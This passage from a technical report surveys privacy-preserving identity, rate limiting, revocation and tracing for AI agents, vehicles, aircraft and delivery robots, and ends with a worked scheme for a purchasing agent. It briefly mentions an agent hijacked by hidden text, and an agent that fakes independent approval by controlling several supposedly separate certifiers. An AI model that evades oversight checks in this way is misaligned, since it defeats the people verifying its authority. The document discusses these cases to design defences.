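The shop can learn almost nothing from the other four hashes, because it would have to guess a 128-bit salt as well as the value behind each one. If the hashes were unsalted, it could find the spending limit in a fraction of a second by hashing every whole number of pounds up to £10,000 and looking for a match.

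A dishonest shop could copy what it received and pose as the agent elsewhere. The insurer can prevent this by including the agent's public key in the signed list, so that the agent has to sign each shop's name and challenge.

The main leak is the list itself, because the hashes, signature and public key are the same at every visit and two shops can match them as easily as an ID number. Fett and colleagues recommend that the issuer supply a batch of credentials with different salts and keys, so the agent can use a new one at each service. The issuer also has to round the issue and expiry dates, because an expiry time accurate to the second could identify the credential. An agent that makes 50 visits a day would need 1,500 credentials a month to use each only once.

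Batches do not hide the agent from the insurer. If a shop sends a list back to the insurer, the insurer can look up which customer the list was for. Fett and colleagues warn that a government issuer might have the power to demand such lists. The issuer's name can also reveal something about the holder, and one of their examples is a vaccination credential from a drug rehabilitation centre.

### Signatures that produce a new proof each time

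With BBS signatures, the agent proves that it holds a signature without showing it, and the proof is different at every visit. The method is named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) is a draft specification.

The insurer combines the five attributes into one point B on an elliptic curve. It picks a random number e and uses its private key x to calculate the signature A, which satisfies

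(x + e)A = B

Finding A requires x, so only the insurer can do it. At each visit, the agent picks a new random number r and sends the shop two points:

A′ = rA and B′ = r(B − eA)

Since B − eA = xA, the second point is always x times the first. The shop can test this with the insurer's public key without learning x.

With small numbers, let x = 3, e = 2 and B = 20G, so A = 4G. If r = 6, the agent sends 24G and 72G. If r = 10 at the next shop, it sends 40G and 120G. Both pairs pass because the second point is three times the first. Another agent with the signature 8G could also have sent 24G and 72G, by choosing r = 3, so the pair does not show which credential it came from.

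The pair is not enough by itself, because anyone who saw it could double both points and get another pair that passes. The agent must also prove that it knows the numbers connecting the pair to a list that includes "insured for £5,000". It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that somebody knows a secret without revealing it. For a single secret s behind a public point S = sG, the proof goes like this:

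1. The agent picks a random k and sends kG.
2. The shop sends back a random number c.
3. The agent replies with z = k + cs.
4. The shop checks that zG = kG + cS.

With s = 5, k = 8 and c = 3, the reply is 23, and 23G = 8G + 15G. An impostor who doesn't know s cannot answer an unpredictable c, and the reply hides s because k is random. BBS does this for all the hidden numbers at once and calculates c by hashing the earlier values, so the agent can send everything in one message. The draft also uses a second random factor, which is omitted here.

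Even the insurer cannot tell which credential produced a proof. However, Looker and colleagues list several other things that can link two visits:

- **The header.** The issuer can attach text that the agent must always reveal. An exact expiry date there would work as an ID, so many agents should share the same header.
- **The shape of the credential.** A proof reveals the number of attributes and the position of those the agent disclosed. Issuers should pad every credential to the same length.
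- **The issuer's key.** An issuer that used a separate key for each customer could recognise all of them, so agents need a way to check that everyone sees the same key.
- **The disclosed values.** Cover of £5,137 might be unique. The agent can use a range proof to show that its cover is at least £1,000 without giving the amount.

*BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a credential format that supports range proofs. A range proof could hide a credential's expiry date by proving only that it is later than today.

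A large quantum computer could forge BBS signatures, but it could not extract hidden attributes from proofs that an observer had stored earlier. Issuers can switch to a new scheme when forgery becomes practical.

### A different name for each service

If an agent presents a fresh proof on each visit, a forum can't recognise a spamming agent when it returns. The agent can instead use a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, a name that stays the same at one service but differs between services. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) shows how to derive these names from a single credential.

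The credential contains a secret number s that the issuer has signed without seeing it. A hash turns the forum's address into a point P on the curve, and the agent's name there is sP. At a pharmacy, whose address gives the point Q, the agent's name is sQ. The agent attaches a proof that it used the signed secret, so it cannot choose a new name after the forum blocks it. The forum and the pharmacy cannot tell that sP and sQ were made with the same s.

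Two services that asked for a name under the same address would get the same name. The agent's software should therefore use the address of the site it is connected to, not one the site supplies. A service can also add a date to the address. A forum that changed the date weekly could block a spammer for the rest of the week but could not build a record over months.

Unlike the hidden attributes, these names are vulnerable to a future quantum computer, which could calculate s from them. Kalos and Bernstein propose replacing the single secret with a list. They expect N secrets to keep the names unlinkable at up to N services, though they have not yet published the proof of this. Each extra secret adds 32 bytes to every proof, so covering 100 services would add about 3.2 kilobytes.

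Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) base an ID system for agents on the same idea. Their AI Frontiers article reports on an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies. An agent registers with a third party, which ties it to a legally responsible person or organisation and gives it pairwise identifiers. Like licence plates, these mean little to a stranger, but the registry can trace them.

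The agent also registers a profile listing the models it runs on, their evaluations, the party it acts for, and what that party has authorised. A service can ignore identity, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A bookshop might not check at all, while a bank would want proof of authority for a large transfer. The registry would hold sensitive details in escrow and release them only through legal process, as part of tracing a misbehaving agent.

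This division is sensible, but the registry could learn where each agent goes from the queries that services send it. Escrow limits who may read those records but does not stop the registry from collecting them. An agent could avoid most queries by carrying its profile as a BBS credential and proving the relevant part itself. Hadfield and colleagues say that existing standards already support such verifiable claims, but they do not choose a cryptographic method.

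They also want the system to cover agents that last for 20 milliseconds. Such an agent has no time to register, so it would have to use credentials from the agent that started it.

### One party with thousands of agents

If nobody can link two visits, nobody can tell whether a thousand agents have one owner or a thousand. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. An attacker can also copy one credential to many agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that enforcing one running copy per identity requires tying the identity to hardware. Bormann's format can bind a credential to a key in a particular device, so each extra identity would need another device.

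A more flexible answer is to limit what each credential can do in a given period. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose the following:

1. An agent's operator registers with an attester, an organisation that checks something costly to fake, such as a company registration or a $100 payment. The attester issues a signed attestation.
2. When the agent first visits a site, it proves in zero knowledge that it has an attestation from that attester. It also sends a nullifier, a number that depends on the attestation, the site's address and the current period.
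3. The site rejects any nullifier it has already seen in that period. The same attestation gives a different nullifier at another site, so the two sites cannot match them.
4. The site issues a credential that is good for, say, 100 requests an hour.

The credential in step 4 is an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential, or ARC. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) defines it as a credential that a client can present a fixed number of times without anyone linking the presentations. It is as if the agent has 100 numbered tickets, each of which produces a different tag. To make a 101st request, the agent must reuse a ticket, and the site can tell from the repeated tag that two requests came from the same agent.

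Below the limit, the site learns only that the agent is one of the attester's customers. That may still help identify the agent if only three of those customers visit the site.

The limit also covers subagents, because an agent has to split its 100 tickets among them. But someone with 1,000 attestations can make 100,000 requests an hour, so the protection depends on the price of attestations. At $100 each, 1,000 would cost $100,000. Operators can also lend each other unused allowances, but the total stays within what the site agreed to serve.

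Anonymity rules out some other controls. Rescorla and Barnes say their scheme cannot support auditing a particular agent's behaviour or keeping a list of banned agents. A site can limit a troublesome agent, or it can stop trusting the agent's attester, which also shuts out all of that attester's honest customers. A forum that needs to block individuals is better off with pairwise names, while anonymous limits are enough for a site that only needs to control its load.

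*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) describes how to issue ARC credentials, but the responsible IETF group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version whose presentations would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer. The group is looking for alternatives. Rescorla and Barnes had rejected BBS partly because it has no obvious route to quantum-safe algorithms. A scheme for agents should therefore be able to change its cryptography later.

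### The cost of a proof

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) measured four ways of limiting requests anonymously. Blind RSA and VOPRF produce single-use tokens, so the issuer does some work for every request. ARC and a related design, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), let the agent make many requests with one credential.

| Scheme | Data the agent sends per request | Server time to check one request | Total server time for 1,000 requests, including issuing |
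|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 300 bytes | 0.04 ms | 2,727 ms |
| VOPRF | 96 bytes | 0.06 ms | 156 ms |
| ARC | 288 bytes | 0.74 ms | 741 ms |
| ACT | 1,867 bytes | 1.79 ms | 1,785 ms |

The totals are the sums of Cloudflare's issuing and checking times. Cloudflare concludes that single-use tokens currently require less server computation than anonymous credentials, but its figures show that this holds for VOPRF but not for blind RSA.

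With ACT, the server returns a new credential after each request, with a lower balance if the request looked suspicious. This gives a site finer control than ARC does, but the agent can make only one request at a time per credential.

A larger practical drawback of ARC and ACT is that the site must hold the issuer's private key. They therefore suit a company that issues credentials for sites it already serves, as Cloudflare does, but not an insurer whose credential any shop should be able to check. With BBS, the site needs only the issuer's public key. Cloudflare did not time BBS, but a formula in the draft by Kalos and Bernstein gives the size of a proof as 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden attribute. The purchasing agent's proof would therefore take 400 bytes, or 512 with a pairwise name.

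A 400-byte proof is trivial for an agent to send once per visit, but it is much too large for an aircraft to broadcast. It would fill 63 ADS-B messages, or about 11 seconds of everything the aircraft sends.

Cars could produce the proofs fast enough but would struggle to check them. At ten messages a second, a car would spend less than 1% of a processor's time creating ARC proofs. Checking the proofs from 100 nearby cars would take 74% of a processor, and checking those from 300 would take more than two processors. Every car would also need the issuer's private key, so a thief who extracted it from one car could issue credentials to anyone. BBS avoids the shared key, but a BBS proof alone is twice as long as a typical car message with its signature and certificate.

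*Comparative Evaluation of PKI and DAA-based Architectures for V2X Communication Security*, an older paper by Angelogianni, Krontiris and Giannetsos, tested a scheme in which a security chip lets a car create its own pseudonyms. Signing a message took 177 milliseconds, against 7 for an ordinary signature. At ten messages a second, signing would need about 1.8 seconds of computing every second. The signing time includes checking each time that the pseudonym was still valid, and the computer was slow, so modern equipment should be faster. Checking a new pseudonym took 184 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres, but checking each later signature took only about 10 milliseconds.

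Cars would gain little privacy from a new proof with every message, because observers can link the messages by position. Pseudonym certificates that last a few minutes, with ordinary signatures, suit fast broadcasts better. The computationally heavy proof makes sense when a car obtains such a certificate, just as it makes sense when an agent starts a visit.

### Recognising an agent by other means

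A serious objection is that a site may recognise the agent anyway, by its network address, the timing of its visits or the way it writes. Looker and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers only the proof, and suggest hiding the network address behind a service such as Tor. Rescorla and Barnes also say that sites may still identify agents by address or by fingerprinting, which uses small technical details that together distinguish one device from another. None of these proposals includes measurements of how often sites could recognise agents in these ways.

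Identifying users by their network address and device may work less well for agents on a large platform than for people. Cloudflare expects such agents to share a small range of addresses and run on the same software and hardware, which makes individual users harder to tell apart. But an agent on a home computer uses its owner's address, so even a proof that reveals nothing else about the owner hides very little from a site that records addresses.

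Pairwise names are especially vulnerable to matching by time of visit. Suppose a pharmacy knows 10,000 agents by their pairwise names, and ten of them visit in any given minute. If an agent visits the pharmacy and an airline in the same minute and the two companies compare records, the airline's visitor could be any of about ten of the pharmacy's agents. If the same two names appear together in another minute, the expected number of other agents that would match both times is 10,000 × (1/1,000)², or 0.01, so the link is nearly certain. A company that handles traffic for both sites would already have both sets of records. Changing the names every week would help, as would random delays between errands when the task isn't urgent.

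Writing style is probably a weaker clue to the user's identity, since thousands of users share the model that writes the agent's messages. But the agent may repeat its user's phrases, and a proof about a credential cannot hide what the agent asks for.

Selective disclosure is still useful despite this objection. Without a shared ID, two sites need detailed records, some analysis and enough visits to match a customer, and they may accuse the wrong person. Deployers could measure the remaining risk with their own logs, because they know which instance made each visit. They could remove the IDs, have a program match visits by time, address and content, and count how many matches were correct.

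## Tracing and removing a misbehaving sender

Blocking a bad sender protects only the receiver that spotted it. To protect everyone else, somebody has to warn the other receivers, withdraw the sender's credentials and sometimes find the responsible party. SCMS, the US certificate system for cars, has the most complete design for this, and it can remove a car without revealing to investigators which car it is.

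### One bad car in SCMS

Suppose a car reports every position three metres too far to the left, so that oncoming drivers get warnings of a head-on collision. Brecht and colleagues use this example, and their design handles it as follows:

1. Cars that notice the problem save the messages and certificates. Each sends a signed report, encrypted so that only the misbehaviour authority, which investigates complaints, can read it.
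2. The registration authority shuffles the reports before passing them on, so that the misbehaviour authority can't follow the reporters' routes.
3. The misbehaviour authority picks out certificates that may belong to one car. It gets the encrypted linkage data for them from the issuing authority, then asks one of the two linkage authorities whether they match. The answer can be a plain yes or no.
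4. If the investigation confirms the problem, the issuing authority finds the request behind one of the certificates and gives the misbehaviour authority a hash of it.
5. The registration authority uses the hash to find the car in its records and refuses it any more certificates. It does not reveal which car it is, but returns two references for the linkage authorities to look up.
6. Each linkage authority supplies a secret seed for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds on a signed revocation list.

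Revocation means withdrawing a credential so that receivers stop trusting it. Step 5 stops the car from getting new certificates, but it may already hold enough for up to three years. The published seeds let receivers recognize and reject those.

### The linkage value

Every pseudonym certificate contains a nine-byte linkage value that looks random. Each linkage authority starts with a random seed s(0) for the car, and the rest follows from three formulas:

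s(i) = H(a, s(i − 1))

p(i, j) = E(s(i), a, j)

v(i, j) = p₁(i, j) ⊕ p₂(i, j)

Here i is the week, j is the certificate's number within the week and a is the authority's ID. H is a one-way hash, and E scrambles its inputs using the seed as a key. The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. The issuing authority XORs the two halves and puts the result, v, in the certificate. A linkage authority that knows only 1011 cannot recognise 1101, because the other half could be anything.

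If the misbehaviour authority revokes the car in week 30, it publishes s₁(30) and s₂(30). Any receiver can calculate the car's 20 linkage values for that week, hash each seed once to get the seeds for week 31, and continue until the car's supply of certificates runs out. It rejects any message whose certificate contains one of these values. Working out the seeds for week 29 would require reversing the hash, so the certificates from earlier weeks stay unlinkable.

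The protection covers only whole weeks, so if the car started misbehaving on a Thursday, the seeds also link its messages from earlier that week. If it keeps transmitting, anyone with the list can recognise it wherever it goes.

A revoked car can still drive, but other cars ignore its messages, including correct ones, so a driver approaching a blind junction gets no warning that the car is there. The design has no way to undo a revocation, so the car can rejoin the system only by repeating its initial set-up. A false accusation is therefore harmful even though it exposes nobody's name.

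### Shorter lists, or none

Each revoked car takes one 40-byte entry on the list. A three-year supply is 3,120 certificates per car, and listing them separately by an eight-byte hash would take about 25 kilobytes. For 10,000 revoked cars, the list takes 400 kilobytes instead of about 250 megabytes.

Brecht and colleagues expect every car to be able to store at least 10,000 entries from the revocation list. If 300 million cars are equipped, that covers only one in 30,000, and a software fault in one popular model could affect more cars than that. They suggest tagging entries by location or severity so that each car can keep the ones most relevant to it. Cars could also pass the list to each other, and in one simulation a single roadside unit could get it to all of Zurich within a few hours.

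*Pseudorandom pseudonym implicit certificates for network-efficient V2X communications* (Trabucco and Ferretti, 2026) proposes shortening each entry to 32 bytes. It derives all of a car's certificates from one master certificate by a one-way calculation. To revoke the car, the authority publishes the master for the current week and receivers calculate the rest. As in SCMS, a revoked car takes up the same space on the list however many certificates it holds.

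The saving on the list is small, but the proposal also replaces the linkage value with a six-bit number. That cuts 66 bits, or about 4%, from a typical 200-byte message, which matters more because cars send messages constantly. But every car has to store about 67 kilobytes of the authority's public keys instead of 32 bytes. More seriously, the design does not support separate linkage authorities, so one organisation could link all of a car's certificates. Trabucco and Ferretti leave a version with separate authorities to future work.

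The alternative is to keep certificates short-lived and refuse new ones to a misbehaving car. If cars held only one week's supply, a revoked car would run out within a week and nobody would need a revocation list. But a car parked underground for two weeks without a connection would also run out. Brecht and colleagues rejected this approach because they could not assume that cars would connect often enough, though this is probably less of a problem for new cars with mobile connections.

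Giving each car a shorter supply of certificates shortens the revocation list even if the list is kept, because an entry can be removed once the car's last certificate expires. For the same number of revocations a week, a three-year supply needs a list 39 times as long as a four-week supply does.

### Aircraft and the public register

An investigator can usually find an aircraft's owner in the public register, or through the FAA if the address is temporary.

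If a forger has copied somebody else's address, the register leads investigators to an innocent owner. Recordings from other receivers may show that the owner's aircraft was elsewhere, but they do not identify the forger. Investigators then have to locate the transmitter from its signals, as Longo and colleagues tried to do for the phantom aircraft near Washington.

ADS-B has no credential to revoke. Receivers could ignore a suspicious address, but that would also hide any real aircraft using it. Authorities therefore have to act against the operator or the transmitter, which may take much longer than updating a list.

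### Reaching whoever runs an agent

The first step is to contact the deployer, which can use the agent's ID to shut it down everywhere at once, as in Chan and colleagues' spamming example.

Revoking an agent's access works best when the agent never holds the credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which an intermediary keeps the passwords and tokens, checks each request against the user's permission, and carries it out. The intermediary can cut off an agent immediately, and a copy of the agent has no passwords or tokens.

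Credentials that expire quickly suit agents better than cars, because agents are usually online and can renew them. If a credential lasts ten minutes, a revoked agent can use it for at most ten more. A million agents renewing that often would make about 1,700 requests a second, a modest load for a large service. But the issuer would learn from the renewals when each agent was active.

Neither method undoes what an agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that even cutting off all of an agent's descendants can miss a message or reservation the agent has already passed to another system. For example, if the agent has booked a hotel room, somebody still has to cancel the booking.

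### Following parent and child links

In Chan and colleagues' scam-call scenario, a user's agent creates subagents with several deployers, and each subagent makes calls through a telephone service. The service records each subagent's ID, which links to the original agent. When victims complain, the police take these records to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the user.

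The police could instead trace network addresses through internet providers. Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs might save time here but would not enable anything new. Scammers could also choose deployers that issue no IDs, so the telephone service would have to require an ID before connecting a call.

Links also help show which agents to cut off. Suppose a firm's scheduling agent and billing agent both use the same email agent, and the firm withdraws the scheduling agent's permission to use it. Cutting off everything downstream of the scheduling agent would also stop the email agent's work for billing. But if the firm cuts off only its own systems, it can miss a subagent at another company whose only permission came through the scheduling agent.

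Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule that avoids both errors. If G is the network of permissions and e is the one withdrawn, the agents that should lose access are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The rule removes every agent that had an unbroken chain of permission from an authorised starting point before the change and has none after it. In a replay of 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for agents, the rule preserved shared agents that still had valid permission in all 320 cases where a full downstream cut-off would have removed one. In artificial networks of 100 to 2,000 agents, the full cut-off wrongly stopped between 6 and 80 agents on average, though those networks were stress tests and do not show how often this happens in practice.

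The rule suits the end of a working relationship, but if the email agent itself is sending scams, the firm should cut it off no matter how many others have authorised it. The rule also does not notify other companies, so another company's agent stays active until that company receives the withdrawal and acts on it.

### Stopping copies

Copying an agent can multiply what it is allowed to do. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and splits into two copies. If both keep the original permission, they can spend 200 in total. A copy that was offline when its parent lost permission may later present the old approval, and a user can restore a backup made before the revocation.

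Their remedy is a ledger that the agents cannot alter. When an agent splits, the ledger gives each copy a new number, divides the remaining budget between them and deactivates the parent in one step. A restored backup also gets a new number, and its budget excludes the money its predecessor has already spent. If the ledger cuts off an agent, that agent's descendants lose permission the next time they try to act.

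The prototype matched the expected decision in all 64 test runs. Zhu and Wang's proof depends on every important action passing through a checkpoint that checks the ledger. A payment can go through such a checkpoint, but a copy on a home computer can still write scam messages and send them by any route without one.

| Measure | If the deployer does not respond | If the user starts again elsewhere |
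|---|---|---|
| Contacting the deployer | Each service has to block the agent separately | The old deployer can close its account but has no control over the new one |
| Revoking the credential | Works if an outside issuer or intermediary controls it | The user gets a new credential, unless issuers can tell that it is the same person |
| Following parent and child links | The trail stops there until a court compels an answer | The user pastes the old instructions into a new chat, with no link |
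| Stopping copies | Copies keep running, but checkpoints outside the deployer can refuse them | The new agent loses the old budget but can ask for another |

Some agents leave nothing to trace. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) warns that an agent using a customer's own browser session may look exactly like the customer. Loosemore recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These work even when nobody knows whether a person or an agent acted.

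### Why one report should not unmask anyone

Suppose a million agents are active, 0.1% of them are bad, and a detector catches 99% of the bad ones but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. Few real detectors are this accurate.

| | Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 990 |
| Innocent | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 |

Only 9% of the flagged agents are bad, so if the deployer gave the police the name behind every flag, it would expose about ten innocent people for each wrongdoer. If instead 1% of all agents were bad, half of the flagged agents would be bad.

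A second detector with the same accuracy would flag 980 of the 990 bad agents and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent ones, so about 91% of the agents flagged by both would be bad. This holds only if the two detectors make independent mistakes. A user with an unusual but harmless habit may set off both, and a competitor can use a hundred agents to file a hundred false complaints. Complaints should therefore count as separate evidence only if they come from unconnected parties and describe different events.

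The response can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Slowing 10,980 agents down for an hour does very little harm to the innocent users, and the deployer can lift the limit. But it can't take back a name it has given to the police or a complainant. In most cases the deployer can warn or stop the agent without giving out the name.

### Who may unmask a user

Brecht and colleagues recommend that the SCMS issuing and linkage authorities require proof of authorisation, such as a signature, for every request from the misbehaviour authority. They also recommend that these authorities limit how many requests they answer and how much they reveal, and keep records for regular audits. The misbehaviour authority should not belong to the same organisation as the registration, issuing or linkage authorities, since it could then bypass these controls.

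An ID system for agents can use similar rules. Suppose a registry encrypts each user's name with a key K and then splits the key so that K = K₁ ⊕ K₂. The registry keeps K₁, a body attached to the courts keeps K₂, and both then delete K. Neither can read a name alone. The police would need a court order naming a particular ID to obtain the user's name, and both bodies would record the request.

A cap on requests makes mass unmasking harder to hide. If the registry normally answers 50 requests a month and stops at 100 until a judge approves more, nobody can quietly submit all 10,980 flagged IDs. Once notifying users would no longer harm the investigation, the registry could also tell them that it has released their names.

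Splitting the key does not protect users if a government goes straight to the deployer. Chan and colleagues warn that an overreaching government could force deployers to reveal who uses particular systems.

### Could agent IDs serve mass control?

The surveillance critique is strongest against schemes in which a central body checks every agent before giving it an ID. The body would have to examine each agent's instructions and memory to judge whether it was safe, and would therefore hold an intimate record of everyone who uses an agent. In countries where courts cannot refuse the government, warrant requirements would offer little protection.

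One reply is to require IDs only for agents run by businesses and governments, much as inspectors check restaurants but not home kitchens. This would protect most private life but miss an individual who uses agents for scam calls. Chan and colleagues would instead limit any requirement to certain activities, such as making large payments or contacting people. That would cover the scammer, but a person's payments and calls can also reveal a lot about them.

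Governments can already demand records from deployers, phone companies and banks, but a common ID would make those records much easier to join. Using names that differ from site to site, as described in the previous section, would remove the common link, although whoever holds the secret behind the names could restore it. Fully anonymous credentials would prevent that, but they would also stop the police from tracing a scammer, because any system that lets a court find one user gives the same power to whoever controls the courts.

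Estonia is planning a shared register where individuals could register an "agent code" linked to them, and authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Experts have warned that the plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. The government has narrowed it so that, at first, each person can register only one agent and companies can't register any. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November.

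The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, argues that agents need state regulation because people may hand them credit card details. *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) also presents registration as a way to close an "accountability gap". The code could help an honest user show which actions were the agent's, but a scammer has no reason to register. The privacy risk depends mostly on whether services keep the code in their own records. If they do, officials could use the register to collect one person's activity from all of them.

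US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). A registry that listed only products and their makers would reveal much less about users than one that listed people, but would be less useful for finding the person behind a scam.

### When the trust authority is the weak point

All of these schemes give a few organisations the power to admit, expose or exclude everyone else. According to Laskov, the security researcher Q Misell considers the architecture of Europe's car messaging sound but calls the organisations that establish trust its weakest link.

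An attacker who broke into SCMS could revoke many honest cars. Brecht and colleagues limit the damage by tying each group of devices to its own revocation list, so that a compromised list signer cannot revoke cars outside its group. They also plan for the loss of a root authority, the organisation at the top of the chain that certifies the others. Independent bodies called electors vote on which roots to trust, and every car can check their signatures. With 2n + 1 electors, a majority is still trustworthy if n are compromised. The electors can replace a root without recalling any cars, although cars that depended on the old one need new certificates.

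North America has not agreed who should run such a system. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) found no commonly accepted certificate policy in the United States or Canada. If two certificate providers do not trust each other's roots, their customers' cars cannot trust each other's messages, and auditors have no agreed standard for checking either provider. 5GAA's draft policy would require signatures from three of five electors. Under the draft, a misbehaviour authority should also cooperate with all approved providers, because a car reported by one provider's customers may have its certificates from another.

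Standards for tracing agents are at an earlier stage. Flanagan reports that the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco included an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. Designers of agent tracing systems will also need to check that supposedly separate authorities really are separate. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that collects approvals from several certifiers with different names, all of which it controls. Their protocol counts certifiers by who controls them, which someone outside the system must determine correctly.

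## A minimal-disclosure scheme for AI agents, worked through

No standards body has yet adopted a complete scheme for identifying AI agents with minimal disclosure. The scheme here combines published parts, and nobody has built or tested it as a whole. Its message sizes, rates and credential lifetimes are illustrative, and a designer with different equipment or risks should change them.

### Requirements, and the failures behind them

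1. Every field must change what a receiver does. Precise lengths and widths made cars much easier to follow in the simulated Luxembourg traffic.
2. The signature must cover a time or a challenge, as well as the place or the order. ADS-B messages have no signature at all, so anyone can invent or replay one.
3. An agent needs its own credential, not its user's login. OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from a body that sets standards for online login, describes private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to email and file systems as the firms' partners. The logs then show the partners doing the agents' work.
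4. A name should last only as long as its purpose requires. A permanent aircraft address lets strangers follow a private jet for years.
5. Spending limits and similar rules must sit outside the agent, because an agent that hidden text has hijacked still passes every identity check.
6. Credentials must expire soon. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents, which makes them almost permanent keys.
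7. Receivers need some evidence that the sender does not control. An aircraft with spoofed GPS often reports that its false position is accurate.
8. No single organisation should be able to connect a person's names with that person's activity. Whoever broke into it or commanded it could track everybody.
9. The designer must decide in advance how receivers treat a missing or failed ID. Otherwise a forger can leave out the signature and pose as an old device.

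### Two delivery robots at a narrow corner

Robots A and B belong to rival companies and approach the same corner from different streets. A tree narrows the pavement there, so only one can pass at a time. Their cameras cannot see round the corner, and even in plain view they show only where the other robot is, not where it will go next. If both stop, they may block the way for somebody in a wheelchair. A broadcast of their planned paths prevents this:

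1. Each robot downloads certificates from a certification body that has tested its model. It holds at most two hours' supply, and each certificate is valid for a different five-minute period.
2. Robot A broadcasts a signed message every two seconds, with its position and its path for the next ten seconds. This slow signal settles which robot transmits first.
3. Robot B picks up the message 40 metres away. It checks the certificate, the signature and that the message is less than a second old.
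4. B starts to broadcast three times a second, and A does the same when it hears B.
5. Both robots calculate that they will reach the tree together, and both apply the same rule. The robot further from the tree waits. If the distances differ by less than half a metre, the robot whose certificate has the lower hash waits.
6. B broadcasts a new path that stops short of the tree, and A continues. Each still brakes for anything its own sensors detect.
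7. At the next five-minute mark, every robot in the city changes its certificate.

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Version, type, size class, pavement or road | 3 |
| Time | 4 |
| Position | 8 |
| Velocity | 3 |
| Path: five points, two seconds apart | 10 |
| Signature | 64 |
| Full certificate, or its hash | 125 or 8 |
| Total | 217 or 100 |

If one message in three carries the full certificate, a robot sends 217 + 100 + 100 = 417 bytes a second at the faster rate. Thirty robots in range would send about 100 kilobits a second, a small load for Wi-Fi. Each robot would have to check about 90 messages a second. *NostrAgent* (2026), which presents a prototype identity system for AI agents, reports offline checks that take less than a millisecond. At one millisecond each, 90 checks would use 9% of a processor's time, although a robot's processor may be slower than the test machine.

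The gap between the robots closes at 3 metres a second, so B has about 13 seconds between first receiving A's messages at 40 metres and meeting it. If the radio loses one message in ten, the chance of B missing three in a row is one in a thousand.

Five-minute certificates took up too much storage in cars, but a robot that connects every hour needs to store only 24 at a time, which take up 3,000 bytes. Since only one certificate is valid at any moment, a thief who steals a set of keys can pose as only one robot at a time.

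To remove a robot, the certification body refuses its next hourly request. The robot then has between one and two hours of certificates left, or 90 minutes on average, so receivers need no revocation list. A cooperative operator can stop the robot by remote control much sooner.

Changing certificates gives only modest privacy. Suppose an observer has two receivers ten minutes' walk apart and can predict a robot's arrival at the second one to within a two-minute window. If another robot passes every ten minutes on average, the expected number of others in that window, λ, is 0.2. The observer's chance of picking the right robot is (1 − e^−λ)/λ, or 91%. On a busy street with a robot every minute, λ is 2 and the chance falls to 43%. A robot can protect its customers a little more by not transmitting once it leaves the pavement for a front door.

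### A purchasing agent at a shop

Harlow Interiors, the small firm whose agent buys furniture and supplies, has given its bank the agent's weekly spending limit of £400 and a list of addresses it may send goods to. Its insurer has issued the agent a BBS credential that expires at midnight. The credential has eight attributes: the responsible party, the instance, permission to buy, cover of £5,000, and four permissions for orders of up to £50, £100, £200 and £400. The agent is trying to buy two chairs that cost £142.

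1. The agent browses without an ID. The shop keeps the basket together with a random session number.
2. The agent gives a delivery address and asks to check out. The shop replies with a random 16-byte challenge and a signed order. The order contains salted hashes of the goods, the price and the address, so the agent can later show the bank some of these and withhold the others.
3. The agent sends a proof that an insurer covers it for £5,000 and that it may buy goods in orders of up to £200. The proof includes a name that the agent uses only with this shop, and it covers the challenge and the order, so the shop cannot reuse it elsewhere.
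4. The agent sends the signed order to the bank but reveals only the shop, the price and the address. The bank checks the address against the firm's list and deducts £142 from the week's £400. It returns an approval that works once, for this order, within ten minutes.
5. The shop's payment company checks the approval, takes the money and sends signed receipts to the agent and the bank.

The shop signs its price before it learns what the agent may spend, so it cannot raise the price to match. The bank keeps a running total of the agent's spending because the credential cannot. Otherwise, an agent whose credential permits £400 orders could show it to ten shops and spend £4,000.

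Published protocols already contain much of this. AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, ties each payment to one order through the order's hash and requires a signed receipt. The shop must sign the order with a method that produces a different signature each time, so that the signature works like a salt. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into a wider shopping protocol, requires separate proofs for the order's terms and the payment.

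The agent reveals three of its eight attributes and hides the other five, so by the draft formula for BBS its proof takes 272 + 5 × 32 = 432 bytes. The shop-specific name adds 112 bytes, making 544. If the signed order takes 1,500 bytes and the bank's approval 500, the whole exchange with the shop comes to 16 + 1,500 + 544 + 500 = 2,560 bytes, much less than a photograph of the chairs.

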